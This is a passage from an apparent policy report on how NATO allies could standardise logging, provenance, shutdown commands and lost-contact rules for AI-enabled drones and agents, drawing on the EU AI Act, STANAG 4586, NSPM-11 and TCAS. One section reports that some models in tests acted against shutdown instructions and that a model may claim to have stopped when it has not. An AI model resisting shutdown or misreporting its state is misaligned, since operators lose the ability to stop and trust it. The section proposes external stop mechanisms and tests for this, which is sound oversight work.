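Several conditions made this possible, and an alliance has only some of them. A handful of browser makers could impose the rule without anyone else's consent. Certificate authorities did nearly all the work, and most website owners never noticed. Chrome exempted existing certificates, which all expired within a few years. A certificate contains almost nothing secret, because sites send it to every visitor.

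#### Receipts for AI output

An alliance could require every report an AI system sends to an ally to carry a signed receipt from a log that both sides trust, and have the receiving system reject reports without one. The sender could keep the record itself and give the log only its hash, which commits the sender to one version without revealing it. If investigators later obtain the record, they can recompute the hash and see whether anyone has altered the record.

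Recording would then be a condition of connection, which a format alone cannot achieve. But logging is harder for AI reports than for Certificate Transparency, which logs the same certificate the browser receives. An AI report is only the end of a process, and investigators want to know which images the model was given, which tools it called, and who approved the result. A sender could hash an almost empty record and still get a valid receipt. The receipt shows only that a record existed at a certain time, so somebody still has to inspect the system to find out whether its records are complete.

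### The European Union's rules for AI logs

The EU AI Act spreads its logging requirements over several articles. *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must make it possible to spot situations in which the system presents a risk, and to monitor the system after sale and in use. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those systems must log the start and end of each use, the database they searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

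Article 12 of the EU AI Act covers what a system must be able to record. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Organisations that use the systems also have a six-month minimum, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*. Under Article 21, a provider that receives a reasoned request from a competent authority must give it access to the logs under the provider's control, and the authority must treat them as confidential.

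None of this applies yet. Article 12 takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act to set these dates, lists delays in preparing technical standards among the problems it responds to. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it is useful to NATO mainly as a source of wording that many suppliers will have to follow in their civil business.

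#### The two draft standards

The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 and the European standard prEN 18229-1, which builds on it, are meant to turn Article 12 into engineering requirements. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international text had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment. The European standards bodies plan to publish their editions of both in mid-2027, about six months before the first of the Act's deadlines.

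ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft international standard that went to a vote in November 2025, requires a maker to choose which events to log according to risk. The maker must log the inputs and outputs that matter for detecting those events, and do so often enough to manage the risk. Its documentation must also explain why it chose those events and what happens when the log's memory fills up.

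The draft includes a duty to record but largely lacks a common format. It lists what an entry can contain, including a timestamp, the source, a code for the type of event and the data itself, but it only recommends timestamps. The model data structure is in an informative, non-binding annex, and each maker must document the structure it actually uses. Two allies could therefore buy conforming systems and find that neither can read the other's logs without writing a converter.

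The introduction to the ISO/IEC draft also states that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. E, the set of events that ought to be on record, therefore changes over time, and an inspector who checks a log against an outdated list may pass a system that does not record newer kinds of failure.

CEN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* improves on a flat six-month retention period. Where a hazard could cause irreversible harm, it would require the maker to keep logs until people can identify the harm and attribute it. The San Francisco investigators needed this rule. However, it is harder to test than a fixed number of months, so a cautious drafter would include both.

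*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from oversight that nobody exercised. Airliners carry a voice recorder as well as a data recorder for a similar reason, since measurements show what the aircraft did but little of what the crew believed. The military equivalent would record what the officer saw on the screen before approving a strike, and how long the officer looked at it.

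### OpenTelemetry and agent records

The missing common format may come from ordinary software engineering. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how programs report what they are doing, has conventions for generative AI that cover agents. They represent an agent's task as a *trace* and each step in it, such as a model call or tool use, as a *span*. Every span carries the trace's identifier, its own identifier and the identifier of the step that caused it. If one company's program passes the trace identifier along when it calls another's, an investigator who later obtains both companies' records can join them into a single sequence.

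The conventions also fix the names of fields, including the operation, the model, the agent, the tool and the amount of text processed. They leave the content of prompts and answers out by default, and a developer has to switch it on. Developers may also sample, which means keeping only some of the traces to save money. A supplier can follow OpenTelemetry to the letter, store one task in a hundred, and delete that one after a week. (The agent protocols MCP and A2A have logging features of their own.)

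OpenTelemetry and the ISO/IEC draft complement each other fairly well, because OpenTelemetry defines the log fields and the draft requires systems to fill them in. If a NATO agreement cited both, the alliance's working groups would mainly have to settle how long to keep the logs and who has the right to read them.

### What an intelligence report should carry with it

In May 2026, British Major General Paul Lynch, NATO's top official for intelligence policy, made a similar call for common metadata and model documentation. In Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel*, he describes two members that each train a model on their own satellite images, with their own labels and priorities. The models' reports contradict each other, and a NATO commander has to decide which to use. Lynch said the next three years would determine whether NATO's standards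 arrive before the technology outpaces them.

Lynch's questions imply that each report should travel with a set of provenance fields:

- the model that produced it, and the nation responsible;
- the data that the model learned from;
- the assumptions that its makers documented;
- the model's confidence, and the threshold at which a commander may act on it in a given context.

To trace a mistake, investigators would also need the model version, identifiers for the source images, the time, the name or role of any human reviewer, and the trace identifier that links to the full log. These fields are easy to add, and a receiving system can reject any report that leaves a field blank.

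Checking that the contents mean the same thing from one nation to the next is much harder. Suppose two nations' models both report 90% confidence, but one is right nine times out of ten and the other only seven. The two reports look identical, so the commander will trust the second one too much. The nations would have to test both models on the same images before recording their confidence scores in the same field, and they may not want to reveal how well their models perform.

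### A chain of six systems

Allied systems will also pass work along. An image might go from one nation's satellite to a second nation's detection model, then through a translation service, a system that merges reports, a planning agent and finally a drone. To reconstruct what happened, an investigator needs a complete record from every one of them. If each of the six keeps one 90% of the time, and their failures are independent, the chance of a full trace is:

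0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

Systems that are each fairly good at keeping records together leave a gap in nearly half of all cases. For a full trace 90% of the time, each system would have to keep its records about 98.3% of the time (0.9^(1/6)).

The answer depends on assuming that the six systems fail independently. A full trace exists 90% of the time if they always fail together, but only 40% of the time if no two ever fail at once. Clustered failures leave more full traces on average, but they may cluster at the worst moments. On flight 1282, the confusion after the accident was the reason nobody saved the recording. If jamming cuts each system's rate to 60% and failures are otherwise independent, a full trace of a jammed mission exists less than 5% of the time (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047).

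With the original 90% and independence, the investigator has at least five of the six records in 89% of cases, including the 35% in which exactly one is missing. If a standard requires the sender and the receiver to both log every message between them, the neighbours' logs will show what went into the system with the missing record and what came out, though not why it acted as it did. This requirement fits naturally in an interoperability standard because it concerns only the traffic between systems.

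The receipt scheme would leave fewer gaps in the record. Each system would have to prove that it had made its record before the next accepted its work, so every finished task would have all six records. But if each system made its record only 90% of the time, 47% of tasks would stop before finishing. Operators would soon demand either better logging or an override switch, and in wartime I expect the override would come first.

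### Secrecy between allies

The main objection to a right to read is that logs reveal secrets. A complete record of how an AI system reached a conclusion shows where particular satellites were pointed, which intercepted messages the system used, and under what conditions the model loses confidence. All of this would be valuable to an enemy. The log's owner may also not be free to share it if part of the input came from a third ally that set conditions on its use. Lynch counts 32 national classification systems within NATO, and says that commercial data already reaches the alliance's intelligence systems mostly through "exceptions and workarounds". Logs would be more sensitive than most of that data.

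Civil aviation's method of investigating accidents is worth borrowing, although an airliner has few secrets and the Chicago Convention does not apply to military aircraft. Investigators get access only after an accident, and only for safety purposes. Allies could agree on a short list of triggers, such as the death of an ally's soldiers or a strike on the wrong target, and on a small cleared team that reads the log on the owner's premises and reports only its findings. A permanent channel into the logs would be more convenient, but intruders could also use it.

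The hashing that protects Certificate Transparency logs can narrow the disclosure further. If the owner has deposited its log's root fingerprint with NATO, then after an incident it can hand over the 40 entries that concern one strike and prove that each was in the log when the fingerprint was deposited, while keeping the other entries secret. Each entry needs random data mixed in before hashing, or an outsider could guess short entries and test the guesses. The owner could still leave out relevant entries, since it chooses which ones to hand over. Numbering entries consecutively helps, because investigators who receive entries 511 to 530 and 532 to 551 will see that 531 is missing.

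An owner can still refuse to share its log, and no data format or receipt will force a government to do so. Refusal is less of a problem for the duty to record, because an ally's system can reject work that arrives without a receipt. Allies use the right to read only after something has gone wrong, when they have already accepted the work and the owner has the strongest reasons to withhold the log. Allies who want that right therefore need to agree on its terms while they can still refuse to connect their systems.

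## Shutdown commands and loss of contact

Investigators can read a log weeks after an incident, but a stop command has to work while the incident is still going on. It also interferes with the owner's system far more than a log does. "Shutdown" covers four separate things:

1. the message that tells the system to stop;
2. the right to send it;
3. the system's response, including its speed;
4. the safe state, in which the system ends up and can stay without doing harm.

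Let Auth be the set of senders who have the right, Safe the set of safe states, and d the longest acceptable delay. A system has the shutdown property if, whenever it receives a stop message at time t:

sender ∈ Auth ⇒ ∃t′ ≤ t + d: state ∈ Safe from t′ until release

In words, when an entitled sender orders a stop, the system reaches a safe state before the deadline d and stays there until somebody with authority releases it. An interface standard can define the message completely and set d, and testers can time a system against it. A standard can also give every sender an identity and specify how a system checks it, but governments decide who belongs in Auth, the set of entitled senders. The safe state is the hardest part to standardise because it depends on the machine. A helicopter drone can hover, for example, but a fixed-wing drone has to keep moving forward to stay in the air.

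### NATO's interface for controlling drones

NATO already has a standard, STANAG 4586, that lets one country's control station fly another country's drone. The clauses below come from a copy of the third edition, dated 9 November 2012 (NATO, 2012), in the French defence ministry's archive. The copy's promulgation date is blank, so the final text may differ slightly, and the current edition (NATO, 2017) may differ more.

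NATO's design has a core control station, which is the same for every drone, and a vehicle-specific module. The station sends standard messages, such as a new heading, and the module translates them into signals the drone can use. The drone's maker generally supplies the module, which can sit in the aircraft, on the ground, or be split between the two. This lets older drones join without a redesign, which was one of the aims, but it also puts much of a drone's behaviour on the maker's side of the interface.

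The standard defines five levels of interoperability, and an ally's access to the stop command depends on the level:

| Level | What the ally's station can do | Standard flight commands, including termination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receive sensor data indirectly | No |
| 2 | Receive sensor data directly from the drone | No |
| 3 | Control or monitor the payload, such as a camera | No |
| 4 | Control or monitor the aircraft, except for launch and recovery | Yes, if it has control |
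| 5 | Control or monitor launch and recovery | Yes |

An ally at level 2 could therefore watch live video of a drone heading for its own troops and have no standard command to stop it.

The levels are independent, so one ally can operate the payload while another flies the aircraft. Weapons commands belong to level 3, along with commands for other payloads. The ally flying the aircraft can still intervene, because its station can take over a payload by specifically requesting it. An ally that controls only the payload cannot take over the aircraft in the same way.

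#### Taking over control

A station asks for control by sending an authorisation request. The request specifies the level sought, whether it is for monitoring or control, and whether it is an ordinary request or an override. If another station already has control, the module must refuse the request unless it is an override.

NATO's text is less clear about what happens when both stations assert an override. The clause on requests lets a station keep control until it disconnects, gives control up, or loses it to another station that asserts an override "while the current CUCS is not" (the CUCS is the core control station). Under this wording, no other station can take control from one that asserts its override first, so an ally that borrows a drone could shut out its owner. The clause on the module's reply omits this exception, so a maker who followed only that clause would let the second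 override win. Two makers could reasonably build systems that behave in opposite ways, and their operators might discover this only during an emergency.

Neither clause lists who may override. Every message carries an identifier for its sender, whose first byte is a country code, such as 18 for Norway or 19 for Poland. A module could use this code to accept overrides only from certain countries, but the code alone doesn't entitle a station to anything. The third edition's list also includes codes for NATO's partners at the time, among them Russia and Belarus.

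A bigger obstacle to an ally's right to stop a system is that the ally can request only two kinds of access, monitoring and control. A government might be willing to let an ally ground its drone over the ally's own territory, but it would also have to let the ally steer the drone. Adding a third kind of access, for stop commands only, would take a small change to the message format, and owners would find it much easier to grant.

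#### Flight termination

The standard has a dedicated command for ending a flight. The station sends it twice, first to arm the termination system and then to execute, which protects against an accidental click. The station can also send a reset. NATO allows at most 500 milliseconds between the operator's input and the command leaving the station, but the standard sets no maximum delay for exchanges between the station and the module.

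The sender can ask for an acknowledgement, which proves that the message arrived. A separate status message reports the drone's termination mode. Neither confirms that the aircraft came down where it should.

The command also does not determine how the aircraft comes down. In its termination mode field, 0 means "not specified" and the values from 1 to 255 are specific to the vehicle. One maker could use mode 1 to deploy a parachute and another could use it to cut the engine regardless of what is below, and both would conform. The module can send its own display pages to the station, and a careful maker would explain the modes there, but an operator who moves between three allied drones in one shift could easily confuse their modes.

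Flight termination is one of several commands an operator might mean by "stop". Under STANAG 4586, a station can command a drone to circle, land automatically or shut down an engine. Circling is a good response if the drone has left its route, but if it has misidentified a friendly convoy as a target, circling keeps it above the convoy with its weapons in range.

A maker can leave out the termination command. The third edition requires a module to support the standard messages for its level, but allows it to declare that it does not support a particular field or even a complete message. There are good reasons to allow this; a two-kilogram hand-launched drone, for instance, may have no termination system. But an alliance that accepts every conforming drone will accept some that cannot carry out the command, because the standard defines the stop message but does not ensure that every conforming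 drone can act on it. The declaration at least lets an ally find out which drones do not support the command, and an alliance that wanted a stronger safeguard could refuse them flight control connections.

#### When the system contains an AI model

In tests, some models have acted against shutdown instructions, so a system's acceptance of a stop message does not prove that it will stop. Designers can instead have a component other than the model carry out the stop. On a drone, a conventional autopilot could take over the flight while a separate circuit blocks weapon release. For a software agent, the harness can remove access to tools, so the model may still produce text but can no longer act on it.

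This also makes an outside test more practical. The testers only need to confirm that the model has no way around the circuit or the harness, without predicting what it would do. They should order the stop halfway through a demanding task and measure the aircraft's flight or the agent's traffic, because a model can report that it has stopped when it hasn't. The same test would suit the messages for cancelling a task in the agent protocols MCP and A2A.

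### When contact is lost

A drone whose link has failed cannot receive a stop message, so the rule for that situation must already be on board. The drone must apply it without information about the cause, which may be enemy jamming, a hill in the way, or a deliberate disconnection by the station.

NATO's glossary for STANAG 4586 says that after a failure such as the loss of the data link, drones "need to automatically carry out recovery actions", which it calls rules of safety. The operator selects these actions while planning the mission, for example by programming a recovery route. Some give the emergency more priority over the mission than others do, so one drone may turn for home at once while another finishes photographing a bridge.

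In its list of functions for each phase of flight, the third edition puts the lost-link strategy, its execution and its monitoring in the vehicle-specific column. The standard also has a heartbeat message, which is sent regularly to show that a connection is alive, and messages for setting up a fallback data link. NATO's separate airworthiness agreement, STANAG 4671, *Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Systems Airworthiness Requirements (USAR)*, has a subpart on the command and control link. An airworthiness standard is a natural place for lost-contact rules because its inspectors examine the aircraft itself.

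If a drone's vehicle-specific module is on the ground, a broken link cuts the drone off from both the module and the control station. The rule for what the drone does when it loses contact therefore has to be in the aircraft's own computer. A tester who examined only the two sides of the standard interface could pass a drone whose lost-contact rule does not work.

#### How long to wait

The first thing the rule must settle is how much silence counts as lost contact. Suppose a drone expects a heartbeat every second and interference destroys one in ten at random. If the drone declares contact lost after k missed heartbeats in a row, the expected number of false alarms in a ten-hour flight is roughly:

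36,000 × 0.9 × 0.1ᵏ

With k = 3, the drone would abandon its mission by mistake about 32 times per flight. With k = 6, it would do so about once in 31 flights. The extra three seconds matter little, since a drone flying at 50 metres per second covers only another 150 metres. But real interference comes in bursts, so a drone behind a hill might need to wait a minute or more, during which it would fly at least three kilometres with nobody able to stop it.

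Allies may reasonably choose different delays. A small drone over a battlefield loses contact constantly and would be useless if it went home each time, while a large one near an airport should react quickly. Safety depends on the other allies knowing each drone's delay before take-off.

#### Why stopping may be unsafe

Every option for a drone that has lost contact has a drawback. Returning home could take it through airspace that another ally is now using, or lead an enemy to its base. Circling uses up fuel, so it only postpones the decision. Landing immediately is safe over an empty field but not over a town. A planner who knows the route can choose between these options in advance, though the choice may be out of date by the time the drone loses contact.

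A defensive system poses the opposite problem, since doing nothing may be the most dangerous response. For example, a ship may have automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles. If the guns switch off when they lose contact with the command network, an enemy can disable them by jamming the network. If they keep firing without contact, they may hit an allied aircraft because they can't receive the order to spare it. A reasonable compromise is to let the guns fire only at objects that approach the ship at a missile's speed, but an allied fast jet might still do the same.

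The first version of DoD Directive 3000.09, the US military's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms that lose communications from selecting and attacking targets that an authorised human operator had not already selected. The rule leaves designers free to decide whether the aircraft goes home, circles or lands. This approach seems right for an alliance too, because a ban on new targets makes sense for almost any drone, whereas a single recovery manoeuvre does not.

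Stopping a software task halfway can be as harmful as stopping a physical one, even though it leaves no wreckage. Suppose an AI agent is reassigning 60 supply trucks between two allied brigades and has sent new orders to 31 of them when it loses contact. If it halts, some units will receive two deliveries and others none. It could instead finish the job or reverse the orders it has already sent.

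Databases handle this with transactions, which group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. The agent could likewise prepare all 60 orders and release them together, so that a stop before the release would leave the old plan intact. This works less well when each step changes the outside world immediately. If a driver has already left with the fuel, the best remedy may be a second order that sends the truck back. Agents that perform such steps need a list of points where they can safely stop.

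#### When contact returns

The drone may then receive old commands along with new ones. An operator might have sent "execute termination" during the outage and then, when the situation improved, "reset". If delayed copies arrive in the wrong order, the drone could end a flight that its operator had decided to save. A timestamp would let the drone put the commands in order. NATO's third edition recommends but does not require one in every message. When it is missing, the receiver must assume that messages came in the order they were sent. Making the timestamp mandatory for stop commands would be a small change.

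The station that lost contact with a drone may have handed its responsibilities to another ally by the time contact returns. A drone that automatically obeys the first station it hears could then obey a crew whose own commanders have already told them to stand down. Drones should therefore require fresh authorisation before leaving their safe state.

#### What an interface standard could require

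Since the right lost-contact behaviour differs between systems, a standard is better placed to require disclosure than uniformity. Before connection, each system would declare in a common format:

- how long it waits before it treats contact as lost;
- what it does then, including its route if it moves;
- how long it can continue;
- what it needs before it resumes its task.

The allies' planning software could then look for conflicts. In the earlier example, where two drones collided over a shared rally point, these entries would have shown that both drones would fly there. A receiving system can refuse a declaration with a blank entry, just as it can refuse an intelligence report with blank provenance fields.

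A declaration may be wrong, so testers still have to cut the link in a trial and watch what the system does. This test is easier for an ally to request than most because it doesn't require access to the owner's code. The testers need a radio they can switch off, a safe place to fly and, for a software agent, a copy of the task that doesn't affect real trucks.

### Who may order a stop

STANAG 4586 gives the stop command to whichever station controls the flight. Governments have their own rules on who should be able to disable a military AI system, and the newest American rule makes an ally's position uncertain.

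The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs national security agencies to ensure that no "commercial entity or adversary" can prevent the use of an AI system that US personnel depend on for their missions, or disable, degrade or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* summarizes this requirement as no "kill switches", with the loss of contracts as the penalty.

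An allied government is neither a commercial entity nor an adversary, so the clause does not mention it. The clause can be read as leaving allies free to hold a stop right if the United States agrees to one. But the memorandum's fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), is broader. It refers to "no entity, commercial or otherwise", which would include an ally, and forbids disabling a system "without prior approval". The narrower wording should prevail because the memorandum is the instruction and the fact sheet only summarizes it. Officials who negotiate with allies may still prefer the broader wording because it is safer for them.

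Under either wording, the ally's right to order a stop depends largely on what counts as approval. If Washington must approve each stop as it happens, the ally can only ask, which is of little use when a drone is 20 seconds from the wrong target. A standing approval, written into an agreement before the systems connect, would let the ally order a stop without asking first. It could be narrow, for example covering only flights over the ally's territory and only the command to land.

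If a private contractor runs the ally's control station or maintains its software, that company would be able to disable a US system. The memorandum does not make clear whether "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" applies to disabling a system or only to modifying it. If it applies only to modifying, the memorandum bars any company from having the capability to disable the system, even with approval, and an ally would have to keep its contractors away from the stop function entirely.

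Suppliers also have reason to be cautious, because the White House memorandum tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year. A company that sells the same drone to the United States and to an ally may leave an allied stop function out of the American version, even if a lawyer could defend including it.

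The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Stopping a system is surely one kind of corrective action, but the definition does not specify who must have the ability, how fast they must act or what state the system should end in. It would support an ally that argued its right to stop a shared system makes the system more controllable. It would also support an American official who replied that a system is less controllable by the United States if a foreign government can switch it off.

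#### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The 2023 version of DoD Directive 3000.09 requires the controls of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to give trained operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or ask the operator for further input. For weapons that use AI, the directive also applies the department's ethical principles, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour.

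The rule about time and area is the most useful of these for an alliance because the weapon stops by default, without needing a message, so the rule still works when contact is lost. Allies could exchange the limits in advance as numbers and coordinates. The provisions on deactivation concern the weapon's own operators and commanders, and give an ally no power to use the procedures.

These rules may already be out of date. NSPM-11 required the directive to be updated within 90 days. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September 2026. It is unclear whether the department has published the revision, so allies should check before relying on the 2023 wording.

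A Senate panel has also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In July, Tan argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) that the department's definitions need an update because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The definitions directly affect shutdown because a planning agent that recommends targets to a human may fall outside the directive, even if the human approves nearly everything it recommends. The directive's provisions on deactivation would then not apply to it.

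#### The European stop button

Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closer to the full shutdown property than NSPM-11 or STANAG 4586's termination command, neither of which covers both the response and the safe state. It requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems that human overseers can intervene in or interrupt through a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The system must then halt in a safe state.

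The duty in Article 14 applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article sets no deadline and does not define a safe state for any kind of system. The provider and standards bodies make those decisions. They know more about the system but may also have an interest in requirements that are easy to meet.

The deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, assigns people to oversee it, and they have the right to press the stop button. An ally that only receives the system's reports would not be a deployer. Like the Act's logging rules, Article 14 does not apply yet and will not cover purely military systems. NATO could still borrow its phrase about a safe state, provided it also required each maker to specify that state and demonstrate it.

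#### Stopping by disconnecting

An ally with no agreed right to stop a mission can still withdraw its support. If a US drone depends on a relay station in the ally's territory, the ally can switch the relay off. The drone then loses contact and follows the instructions its planners loaded before take-off. It may fly home, as the ally presumably hopes, or finish the mission the ally objected to.

The United States might regard an ally's control of the relay as a capability to degrade the drone, which the fact sheet's wording seems to cover. But a government can hardly give up control of equipment on its own soil, and the United States can depend less on the relay by arranging a second link. The lost-contact rule is therefore the part of shutdown that allies most need to settle before they connect. It will apply whether an enemy jams the link or a partner withdraws, and allies can agree on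 it without first agreeing on who may order a shutdown.

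## Limits on behaviour that a connected system can check

A stop command deals with behaviour that has already gone wrong. Allies also want to keep each other's systems within agreed limits from the start, such as below a certain height or outside a certain area. A standard can carry such a limit only if somebody notices a breach. A connected system is well placed to notice because it is there throughout the mission, but it can observe only the messages it receives and the movements its sensors can follow.

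Let obs(σ) be everything that another system can observe of a run σ. That system can check a limit P if, for all runs σ and σ′:

obs(σ) = obs(σ′) ⇒ (σ ∈ P ⇔ σ′ ∈ P)

A connected system can check a limit only if any two runs that look the same from outside either both respect the limit or both break it. An ally whose radar can measure height can check "Stay below 1,000 m". It can't check "Attack only vehicles that you have good reason to think are military", because a drone that weighed the evidence and a drone that guessed may send the same message and hit the same vehicle. Limits on intent, on the quality of a judgement or on how a model was trained mostly can't be checked this way either, so allies have to test for them before connection, if they can test for them at all.

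Whether a limit can be checked also depends on who is observing. An ally without radar must rely on the height the drone reports, so it can check only that the reported height is below 1,000 m.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

Airliners observe one another's movements on every flight. ICAO, the UN aviation agency, sets the standard for airborne collision avoidance systems (ACAS), and the most common product that meets it is TCAS II. It ignores air traffic controllers' instructions and the pilots' plans, so that it still works when either is wrong. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), from the organisation that coordinates European air traffic, describes an encounter between two equipped aircraft:

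1. Each aircraft has a transponder, a radio that replies automatically to queries. TCAS queries the transponders nearby and uses the replies to track the other aircraft's distance and height.
2. Typically 20 to 48 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, TCAS announces "Traffic, traffic". The pilots look for the other aircraft but must not manoeuvre yet.
3. If the danger remains, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point, TCAS prepares a *resolution advisory*, such as an instruction to climb. It first checks whether the other aircraft has sent a message that restricts its choice.
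4. If no message has arrived, TCAS picks the direction that best suits the positions of the two aircraft. An aircraft that is going to climb sends the other a restriction, "do not pass above".
5. The other aircraft's TCAS picks the opposite direction and sends back a restriction of its own. Both repeat their messages at least once a second until the danger has passed.
6. The pilots disconnect the autopilot and start to follow the advisory within five seconds.

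Sometimes both systems pick the same direction at the same moment. The aircraft with the lower transponder address then keeps its choice, and the other reverses. Each 24-bit address is unique, so the systems never need to negotiate. EUROCONTROL calls the word "coordination" misleading because each aircraft simply announces what it intends to do.

The rule is also narrow, since it settles only which aircraft climbs and which descends. Each system works out how steeply. If several aircraft are involved, they coordinate in pairs. TCAS can also advise a crew about an aircraft that has no TCAS, provided its transponder reports its altitude, but it cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

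#### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002 a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev Tu-154 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people, according to the German accident investigators' report (BFU, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004). Both aircraft had the collision-avoidance system TCAS and had been flying at 36,000 feet. A Swiss controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later the Tupolev's TCAS issued a command to climb, and the Boeing's issued a command to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. Eight seconds before the collision, the Tupolev's TCAS issued a command to climb faster.

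The two aircraft had exchanged the right messages. But the BFU found that ICAO's rules on how pilots should react to an advisory were ambiguous, and that national regulators and equipment makers had interpreted them differently, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. An alliance could easily make the same mistake by standardising a message and leaving each member to decide what its crews do when they receive it.

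ICAO has since made its rules much clearer. Pilots must follow an advisory even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre against it. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path. But the controller may not know about the advisory until the pilot finds time to report it. The BFU therefore recommended that ICAO develop an automatic link to show advisories to controllers (quoted on a pilots' forum in *Sky-crashGuide report released*, 2004). Some states have introduced such a link, but more than 20 years later EUROCONTROL notes that ICAO has published no provisions for operating it.

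The TCAS software changed as well. It could already reverse its advice during an encounter, but it missed some cases in which both aircraft were moving the same way. Version 7.1 added a check that each aircraft is moving as its advisory requires. If one isn't, TCAS reverses the advice to the crew that has been complying. If both aircraft at Überlingen had carried this version, TCAS would probably have told the Boeing's crew to climb while the Tupolev descended. The older software relied too much on the other aircraft's announcement when it could also track that aircraft's movement.

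Europe has required version 7.1 since December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision. SKYbrary's page *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)* reports that many aircraft elsewhere, notably in the United States, still use older versions.

#### How often pilots follow the advice

The clearest evidence on compliance comes from 12 months of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used these recordings to score 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. They scored them in two ways: one method applied the industry's published thresholds strictly, and the other allowed for a pilot's reaction time and the time an aircraft needs to change direction.

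By the more lenient method, pilots had correctly followed 55% of advisories after eight seconds and 54% after twelve. Drozdowski and Michalski give 38% in *What's going on up there?*, apparently from the strict method, with 58% ignored or flown in the opposite direction. Results were worst for orders to climb or descend. FlightGlobal reported that compliance with them never exceeded 30% and that opposite reactions reached 22%.

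Manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS advisory is particularly dangerous because the other aircraft's TCAS has already limited its own choice of advisory to be compatible. EUROCONTROL warns that a crew that ignores its advisory may leave the other aircraft less protected than if the crew's own aircraft had no TCAS. The argument for a shared standard therefore depends on members following it, since a system that departs from what it announced can do more harm than one that announces nothing.

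These figures do not mean that TCAS fails half the time. TCAS is a last resort on top of air traffic control, so it can tolerate non-compliance that would be alarming in a system working alone. In Europe, aircraft still have the minimum separation controllers require when more than two-thirds of advisories are issued. Some of the responses scored as incorrect were only weak or excessive, and the aircraft ended up within both 400 feet vertically and 0.4 nautical miles horizontally of each other in only 1.1% of cases.

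One remedy is to automate the response. Airbus offers a function that lets the autopilot fly the advisory. ACAS sXu, a version for small drones, is designed to respond automatically, normally within one second, but it does not coordinate its manoeuvres with the TCAS II on an airliner. A European Union (2025) regulation requires TCAS II version 7.1 or its successor, ACAS Xa, on larger turbine-powered aeroplanes but exempts uncrewed aircraft. Allies cannot assume that the civil system will make their drones avoid one another.

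### Identification friend or foe

Military forces face a harder version of the same problem, because some of the aircraft they detect are hostile. In identification friend or foe (IFF), a missile battery, ship or aircraft sends a coded radio challenge, and a friendly aircraft's transponder sends back the correct reply. In the encrypted modes, the challenger and the transponder both hold a secret key, and an enemy without the key cannot compute a valid reply.

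A valid encrypted reply is therefore strong evidence of a friend. The absence of a reply is much weaker evidence of an enemy, since the transponder may be broken or switched off, or either side may have loaded the wrong key. If E enemy aircraft and F friendly ones are in the area, no enemy can reply, and a share s of the friends fail to, then:

P(enemy | no reply) = E / (E + sF)

With 2 enemy aircraft, 500 friendly ones and a failure rate of 2%, ten friends and two enemies are silent. A silent aircraft is then an enemy only one time in six. With 20 enemies in the same area, the chance rises to two in three. The same silence should lead to different decisions on different days, but a missile battery may have no way of knowing how many aircraft of each kind are around it. (Civil aircraft, which do not carry the military keys, make the problem worse.)

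#### The Tornado over Kuwait

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises an inquiry into this kind of mistake. On 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery detected a Tornado returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. The Patriot's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, and displayed it as heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, killing both men aboard the Tornado.

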